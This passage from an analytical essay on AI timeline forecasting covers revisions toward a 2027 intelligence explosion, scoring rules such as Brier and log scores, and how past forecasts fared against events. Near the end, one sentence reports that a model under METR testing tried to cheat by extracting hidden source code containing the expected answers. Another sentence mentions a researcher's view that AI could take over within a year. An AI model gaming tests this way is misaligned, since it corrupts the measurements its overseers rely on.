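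The research-taste method makes the strongest case for 2027 because it only requires the pace of the past year to last another year, not an intelligence explosion. But it depends on a guess about how good AI's research taste is now. The filtered model gives an earlier date partly because, in its typical future, AI already matches a median researcher in September 2026.

METR's report was new evidence and justified a large revision. Whether the revision should have been this large depends on how far to trust the estimate of a twofold acceleration, given that METR would not have been surprised by 1.3x and Anthropic had redacted most of the best evidence. If the true figure were 1.3x and AI caused 80% of the acceleration, AI would be speeding up progress by only about 1.2x, which is what Greenblatt had expected for the year, and the biggest reason for the revision would disappear.

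Moving from 18% to 50% multiplies the odds by about 4.6. By Bayes' rule, Lifland must therefore have thought that everything he learned between August and November was at least 4.6 times as likely if an Automated Coder was coming in time as if it wasn't. That ratio is believable for a well-measured doubling of the pace of progress, but it looks high given METR's error range, unless other evidence contributed a good deal. The group mentions many other factors but calls METR's report the biggest single one.

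The title of the group's post, *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*, is much stronger than its forecast. A median in November 2027 means only slightly more than an even chance by the end of the year, and the forecast assumes that nobody slows AI down. Even a small chance of a slowdown could therefore bring the overall probability below 50%. The forecasters also call for an industry-wide pause, and the more people they persuade, the less likely an intelligence explosion in 2027 becomes.

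### Replies to the update

Mowshowitz (2026) gave the most detailed reply, in *Quickly, There's No Time*. He agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 below 50%, though "not so far under". He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, assuming nobody slows AI down. He worried that some people now treated superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline rather than a possibility.

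His estimate may differ from the AI Futures Project's by ten percentage points. Someone at 45% and someone at 55% disagree about whether the event is more likely than not to happen in 2027, but they should make almost the same preparations.

Mowshowitz also complained that many forecasters were only correcting for their earlier failure to listen. Anthropic and OpenAI had described their accelerating research for months, so he asked why anyone had needed METR to confirm it. His complaint is partly fair, since Anthropic had reported its 4x survey result in April and the group had already used it in August. But an outside estimate is stronger evidence than a company's account of itself, particularly when the company is about to sell shares. People who had discounted the companies' statements therefore had good reason to change their forecasts when METR broadly agreed with the companies.

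Other well-known figures have also changed their estimates. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano now thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months and has called for a pause. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Wiblin recalls that a year earlier, Patel's interviews had spread the view that AI couldn't do significant jobs until it became far more reliable or learned continually, as people do.

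These changes of mind aren't independent, because nearly all of them followed METR's report and many of the forecasters consult one another. Greenblatt, Kokotajlo and Lifland all commented on Cotra's post, for example.

### The case for later dates

Someone can accept METR's estimate and still doubt the new dates, because METR's evidence is strongest on well-specified tasks. AI did badly on the tasks that needed judgement in METR's November update, a result that did not surprise the sceptic Sayash Kapoor. Even if AI has doubled the pace of work that a program can score, it may have sped up work that needs judgement much less.

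Wiblin made a similar case in July. He argued that AI improves fastest where it gets plenty of feedback on whether it is succeeding, and that coding provides more of this feedback than almost any other work. He also said coding is a shrinking part of what people at AI companies do, because AI has taken over so much of it. Some of the messy, long-running work that remains could trail coding "by many, many years". He described trials in which AI managed a real café and a shop. It dealt with staff, suppliers and government paperwork, but struggled to run a business.

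This is a direct objection to extrapolating Anthropic's automation levels. Wiblin spoke before METR published its report, but the report contains little evidence about messy work that would answer his objection.

Someone could accept all of Wiblin's points and still expect an Automated Coder by the end of 2027, with only a small chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher by then.

The AI Futures Project reports that in August Lifland moved his forecast later than the model's, mainly because the model might contain unknown mistakes and because companies might run short of useful training data. Halstead thought the model was too confident, and he lowered its 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%. The model had not predicted the speed-up that METR reported, which supports Lifland's suspicion of mistakes, though this one may have made the model's dates too late.

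Larger groups of forecasters have generally expected later dates. In 2025, FutureSearch estimated that several steps on the way to a Superhuman Coder would take two to four times as long as Lifland estimated. In December 2025, an average of questions on Metaculus and Manifold gave a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2030. A 2023 survey of AI academics gave a median of 2047 for machines outperforming people at every task, and 2116 for automating every occupation. Many people would consider those two questions almost the same, yet the medians differ by 69 years, so the academics' answers are very weak evidence about 2027.

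Recent experience is also a reason not to rely too heavily on cautious groups of forecasters. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding forecasting record on geopolitical questions, had underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Developments these leaders predicted within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

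### Why medians move further than probabilities

The AI Futures Project's dates have swung by years, but the matching changes in probability for the end of 2027 were often small. If a forecaster spreads her probability thinly over the years around her median, even a small change in probability moves the median a long way:

change in median ≈ probability moved from after the median to before it / probability per year around the median

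Suppose new evidence leads a forecaster to move ten percentage points of probability from late dates to early ones. Her median moves about two years earlier if she gives five points to each year around it, but only three months earlier if she gives 40 points to the year it falls in.

Kokotajlo's oldest forecasts are an extreme case, in which a ten-point increase in probability moved the estimated median about 20 years earlier. In 2018 he gave a 30% chance that machines would match human intelligence by 2040, and in early 2020 he gave 40%. The AI Futures Project estimates that these forecasts correspond to medians of about 2070 and 2050.

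Lifland's forecasts for the Automated Coder show the same effect near the deadline. In December 2025 he gave a 10% chance by the middle of 2027 and a 50% chance by the middle of 2032. In August 2026 he still gave a 10% chance by June 2027, but his median had moved two and a half years earlier. If we draw straight lines between the published points, his probability for the end of 2027 rose only from about 14% to 18%. Eight months had passed without the event, so he must have become somewhat more optimistic to keep the 10% date unchanged, but he mostly changed his view of the years from 2028 to 2032.

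When a forecaster's median is close to the deadline, a small revision can change the probability a lot. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 40% probability to the period between January and November 2027, an average of four percentage points a month. At that rate, a three-month delay would lower his probability for a deadline in that period by about 12 points. His seven-month revision in August could therefore have changed his probability for the end of 2027 by more than Lifland's revision of two and a half years changed Lifland's.

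Subtracting one median from another also overstates the time between milestones. In spring, Greenblatt's medians for parity in AI research and for TED-AI were about three and a half years apart, but he expected only about 1.75 years between the two if parity arrived before 2035. Each milestone has some chance of arriving very late, and those chances add up, which pushes the later median further out. If parity came in December 2027, adding three and a half years would put TED-AI in mid-2031, while Greenblatt's estimate would put it in autumn 2029 or sooner, because he thinks the next step will be faster if parity arrives early.

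## What will the outcome prove about the forecasters?

Whatever happens by the end of 2027, some forecasters will say it proves them right. How much it proves depends on the probabilities they gave and how people score them.

### Why scoring rules reward honesty

The main alternative to the Brier score (the squared error) is the logarithmic score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower is better for both scores. A forecaster who gave an event a 30% chance gets a logarithmic score of 1.20 if it happens and 0.36 if it doesn't, because she gave that outcome 70%.

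Both rules reward people for stating what they really believe. Suppose a forecaster thinks the event has a chance b, but says q. Her expected Brier score is:

b(1 − q)² + (1 − b)q² = b(1 − b) + (q − b)²

She can't change the first term on the right, and the second is zero only if q equals b. If she believes 30% but says 10%, her expected score worsens from 0.21 to 0.25, and her expected logarithmic score worsens from 0.61 to 0.76.

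Some sensible-looking scoring rules reward forecasters for misstating their beliefs. If the penalty were the plain distance between forecast and outcome, someone who believed 30% would expect a penalty of 0.42 for saying 30% and 0.30 for saying 0%, so she would do better to exaggerate. Prizes can create the same incentive even under a good rule. If only the best of 400 forecasters wins anything, a bold forecast may have a better chance of winning than an honest one.

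The Brier and logarithmic rules differ mainly in how they score confident mistakes. If an event happens, forecasts of 1% and 0.1% get nearly the same Brier score (0.98 and 1.00). Their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 6.9, and a forecast of 0% gets an infinitely bad logarithmic score.

### 6% against 50%

Suppose two people forecast the same event. One says 6%, Greenblatt's figure for powerful AI by early 2027, and the other says 50%.

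| Forecast | Brier score if it doesn't happen | Brier score if it happens | Log score if it doesn't happen | Log score if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 0.0036 | 0.8836 | 0.06 | 2.81 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

If the event doesn't happen, the result favours the first forecaster by a likelihood ratio of only 0.94 / 0.50, or 1.88, because the first gave that outcome a 94% chance and the second gave it 50%. If you had trusted them equally, you should now be about 65% confident that the first has the better method. The second forecaster's Brier score is about 70 times as high as the first's, which makes the evidence look much stronger than it is. The gap between their logarithmic scores, 0.63, measures the evidence directly because it is the natural logarithm of 1.88.

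If the event does happen, the ratio is 0.50 / 0.06, or 8.3 in favour of the second forecaster. Your confidence in her should then rise from 50% to 89%. Todd, for example, gave AI only a 7% chance of solving a major open maths problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, by December 2027, and it solved one in September 2026. His Brier score on that question is 0.86.

Forecasts that are closer together are even harder to separate. In August, Lifland's published curve implied about an 18% chance of an Automated Coder by the end of 2027, and Kokotajlo's implied just over 50%. If none arrives by then, the result will favour Lifland's forecast over Kokotajlo's by less than 2 to 1. For forecasts of 45% and 55%, the ratio would be only 1.2, whether or not one arrives.

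If the real chance was 50%, the person who said 6% will still get the better score half the time, by luck. But if these two gave 6% and 50% for five unrelated events and none happened, the ratio would be 1.88 to the fifth power, or about 23.

### Getting more evidence from 2027

Forecasters can answer many related questions, such as next June's time horizon, a company's revenue and the success rate of its agents. Comparing their answers works best when they differ greatly in skill. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares ten professional forecasters from Metaculus with a team of the ten best AI forecasting bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question over the summer, but two equally good teams would show a gap at least that large 93.5% of the time. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points, which was statistically significant.

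The forecasters must also disagree about the answers to the questions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that people who expected AI to beat humans at every task by 2030 scored about as well in a survey about 2025 as people who expected it later. Two people can agree about next year's benchmark scores but disagree about what a high score means. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, who has argued that human-level AI is decades away.

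Skill may not transfer between kinds of question either. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, and that researchers need to learn how this success declines on other kinds, including conditional ones. The same doubt applies to people, so a good record of predicting next month's benchmark scores is only modest evidence that someone can predict an event that has never happened.

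A second approach is to score each forecaster's whole curve by adding up the Brier scores for several deadlines. Suppose two forecasters both have a median in 2029. One gives 30% by the end of 2027, 48% by the end of 2028 and 60% by the end of 2029. The other gives 5%, 20% and 80%.

| When the event happens | Total score, spread-out forecast | Total score, concentrated forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.92 | 1.58 |
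| 2028 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| 2029 | 0.48 | 0.08 |
| Later | 0.68 | 0.68 |

The outcome in 2027 alone can't show which forecast was better. If the event doesn't happen that year, the concentrated forecast will be ahead, but an event in 2028 would reverse the order.

Forecasts that give a distribution over a quantity settle sooner. The market *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?* (2025) divided the possible answers into six ranges. At one point traders gave a 22% chance to 16 hours or more. The answer probably fell in that range, since Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours by February. If it did, adding up the scores for each boundary gives more credit to a trader who favoured 12 to 16 hours than to one who favoured less than six.

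Finally, you can score the forecasts people make as the date approaches. If two people both start at 37% and the event doesn't happen, one might move to 34%, 28%, 20% and then 10%, and the other to 60%, 35%, 65% and then 30%. Their average Brier scores over all five forecasts are 0.08 and 0.23. Everyone should forecast on the same days, because later forecasts can draw on more information. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that Kokotajlo came 41st out of 413 in the 2025 survey, but eighth among the 138 who answered before OpenAI announced its o3 model.

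### Why twenty questions can be worth two

All these methods are weaker than they look, because the answers depend on the same few models and companies. If the errors on any two questions have a correlation of ρ, then n questions carry about as much information as this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the correlation between questions is 0.5, twenty questions provide about as much evidence about a forecaster as 1.9 independent ones, and adding more questions can never raise that equivalent above two. If the correlation is 0.1, twenty questions are equivalent to about seven independent ones.

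Ajeya Cotra's forecasts for 2026, on her blog Planned Obsolescence, show how correlation between forecasts affects a verdict on the forecaster. She listed five things she was about 80% confident that AI would be able to do by the end of the year, including organising a child's birthday party and solving the hardest problem in the International Mathematical Olympiad. If the five were independent, she would have about a 1 in 3,000 chance of getting them all wrong, and doing so would be good reason to stop trusting her method. If one cause decided all five, the chance would be 20%, and getting them all wrong would count against her method about as much as getting one wrong.

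She also listed five things AI probably still wouldn't do. One was writing, from scratch, a paper fit for a top journal in mathematics or theoretical computer science, and AI has clearly done that. She expected to be wrong about one of the five, so this doesn't count against her unless she is wrong about others too.

### What past scores show

The 2025 survey is the best-documented test so far. It had 421 participants, mostly people early in their careers who expected rapid progress. These are their median forecasts for the end of 2025, made around the end of 2024.

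| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine-learning problems (human expert = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity challenges | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard maths problems | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
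| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The miss on SWE-bench matters most here, because SWE-bench was the main test of ordinary programming. In Epoch AI's own runs, all the models together had solved 87% of the problems, so a single model would have had to beat their combined total to score 88%.

The revenue forecast was about half the true figure, partly because the survey gave participants a starting figure that was too low. That figure, $4.7 billion, relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but the total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. If participants had applied the same growth to the right number, they would have forecast about $22 billion, which is still far too low.

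They also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for AI autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score was 0.26, slightly worse than saying 50% every time. But there were only three questions and they were closely related, so the score is mostly evidence of one mistake, the low forecast for weapons.

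The AI Digest, which ran the survey, opened another for 2026 that covers uplift among other topics. Nobody can score it fully until the year ends, but several other forecasts can already be compared with events.

In January, Cotra forecast a 24-hour time horizon, with 15 hours as her 20th percentile and about 40 as her 80th. By 5 March, after the release of Opus 4.6, she was calling her software forecasts "much too conservative". Traders on Manifold's *Best METR 50% Time Horizon in 2026* had been slightly more cautious than Cotra early in the year. Their median was between 20 and 21 hours, and they gave a 14% chance of more than 40.

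Larger panels were cautious too. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May, AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public predicted the best 80% time horizon at the end of 2026. Before the survey closed, METR had already measured a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes, longer than the public's median forecast for the end of the year.

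| Forecaster | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What is known in early December |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, January | 50% horizon of 24 hours | About 40 hours |
| Manifold traders, early 2026 | 50% horizon of 20 to 21 hours | About 40 hours |
| Experts, spring | 80% horizon of 3.4 hours | Probably 3 to 7 hours |
| Superforecasters, spring | 80% horizon of 3.5 hours | Probably 3 to 7 hours |
| Todd | 80% horizon of 6 hours | Probably 3 to 7 hours |
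| Cotra, January | 169 on Epoch AI's capabilities index | At least 166 |
| Cotra, January | Annualised revenue of $110 billion for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | OpenAI and Anthropic alone passed $100 billion by July |
| Superforecasters | Annualised revenue of $90 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic | $100 billion by July |

The index score comes from Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Stronger models have come out since, so Cotra's 169 looks about right. Her horizon forecast wasn't terrible either, because one result in five should land above a forecaster's 80th percentile. Faisal points out that METR's new tasks rely mostly on estimates of how long people would take, so the 40 hours is a rough figure.

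The experts' longer-range forecasts look much worse. Their median date for an 80% horizon of eight hours was 2030, and the superforecasters' was 2028. At the current doubling time, AI will reach that horizon by about May 2027.

### Do the errors run in one direction?

Todd found that almost everyone had underestimated how fast AI would improve, and so had he. He predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was more than most people expected, but it reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a problem like the Millennium Prize Problems was about 2054.

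AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) gives the opposite impression. This anonymous site grades the "loudest public predictions" about AI. By September it had settled five, and only one, a gold medal at the mathematical olympiad, had come true. The other four, including Amodei's forecast about 90% of code, all overestimated the speed of progress.

Much of this contrast comes from the choice of forecasts. A prediction that something will happen by a date can be wrong only if the date is too early. If AI wins the medal two years before the predicted date, the ledger lists the prediction as a hit, even though the forecaster expected progress to be slower. Widely publicized predictions are also likely to be bold. Todd's comparison of median forecasts with measured values can catch errors in both directions, so it is better evidence about the typical forecaster.

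Even so, forecasters have erred in both directions. They have mostly underestimated how fast benchmark scores and revenue would rise, but overestimated how fast public concern and SWE-bench scores would. Naam finds that the time horizons in *AI 2027* are more than 110 times as long as those on real work inside OpenAI and Google. This gap is a good reason not to read a benchmark forecast as a forecast about jobs, but it isn't a fair test of the original curve, which forecast performance on METR's kind of task.

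Many of the slow forecasts also share a cause. Todd explains that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. If others did the same, a dozen misses may come from one wrong judgement, and forecasters may already have corrected it, as Todd says he had by the end of 2025.

Making every forecast for 2027 more aggressive by some fixed amount would therefore be a mistake. When Cotra revised her forecasts in March, she guessed that the 50% horizon would be over 100 hours by the end of the year. With a few weeks left, that looks too high by more than a factor of two. In the same post, reprinted from Planned Obsolescence, she kept a 10% chance that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2026. That almost certainly won't happen, but its failure to happen would hardly count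 against her, since it would favour someone who said 2% by a likelihood ratio of only 1.09.

### Endings that people will dispute

Suppose a question requires an 80% horizon of 40 hours and METR reports 38. The answer is No, because the two sides agreed to use METR's figure. But with an error as large as ErnestScribbler's largest, the true horizon could be anywhere from 17 to 87 hours, so a report of 38 hours is nearly the same evidence as a report of 42. Forecasters should settle the bet by the Yes or No answer, but revise their views based on the number of hours reported.

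Cheating makes near misses even harder to judge. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated the model's attempts to cheat, which included extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Both sides should decide beforehand whether to count such a run as a failure or exclude it.

An Automated Coder that arrives in February 2028 would be another kind of near miss. A forecaster who had given 50% by the end of 2027 would say that she was almost right. She may have a point, but by the same standard she would be almost wrong if it arrived on 28 December 2027. Scoring the probabilities she gave for a range of dates, instead of just one, deals with both cases. If it arrived in February, a sceptic who gave 6% by the end of December and 8% by the end of March would beat her on the December question but get a poor Brier score of 0.85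 on the March one.

The public may also learn of a capability only after the deadline. METR (2026) recorded its observations of Claude Mythos 5.2 on 23 September and published them on 9 November, 47 days later. It thought the model probably couldn't fully automate AI research. If it had thought the model probably could, a question that closed on 30 September and allowed no later evidence would have been resolved incorrectly. The August time-horizon market allowed two extra months for results, which would have covered this delay. For a secret system inside a company, six months would be safer. After that, the verdict should be final for the bet, but anyone studying the forecasters' records can still correct it.

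Those who define a milestone sometimes change it. The 2025 survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion, and the median forecast was 40%. OpenAI then removed the category, which voided the question. Even a careful survey can define a milestone in two ways. The Forecasting Research Institute asks when most of its panel will agree that artificial general intelligence exists. The main text requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, while a footnote requires it to beat the best human performance, so a panellist's answer could depend on which definition they use.

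The fair rule is to score a forecast by its original definition and treat a new definition as a new forecast. The AI Futures Project's change of milestone from the Superhuman Coder to the Automated Coder was reasonable, but an Automated Coder in December 2027 wouldn't by itself fulfil the April 2025 forecasts of a Superhuman Coder. The same rule applies to a sceptic who, once AI can do the programming, adds that it must also run a business.

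A slowdown is a harder problem because it voids any forecast that assumed there would be none. People are more likely to slow AI down when it is advancing fast, so the voided cases will include many in which the bold forecasters would have been right. In the earlier example of 100 futures, the event would happen in 60% of them if nobody ever intervened, but it happens in only 51% of the futures where nobody does. A forecaster who correctly said 60% for AI at full speed would look overconfident when scored only on those futures. She should therefore also publish an unconditional probability of the event and a probability of a slowdown, because both can be scored whatever governments do.

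### What each side should commit to

Once both sides have agreed on the resolution criteria, the believer should say what she will conclude if the deadline passes without automation. For instance, if no Automated Coder had arrived by the end of 2027 and Kokotajlo had learned nothing else, the median on his August curve would move to about the middle of 2029. The sceptic should name a result that she would accept as automation even if programmers still had jobs, and say how much it would change her view of later years.

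They should also publish probabilities for a later date. Suppose their forecasts look like this:

| | Believer | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2027 | 50% | 6% |
| By the end of 2030 | 85% | 36% |
| By the end of 2030, if it hasn't happened by the end of 2027 | 70% | 32% |

An observer who trusts the two forecasters equally starts at about 60% for the event happening by the end of 2030. If 2027 passes without it, she should lower that to 45%. About two thirds of the drop would happen even if she still trusted them equally, because both forecasters would lower their own estimates. The other six points or so come from trusting the sceptic more.
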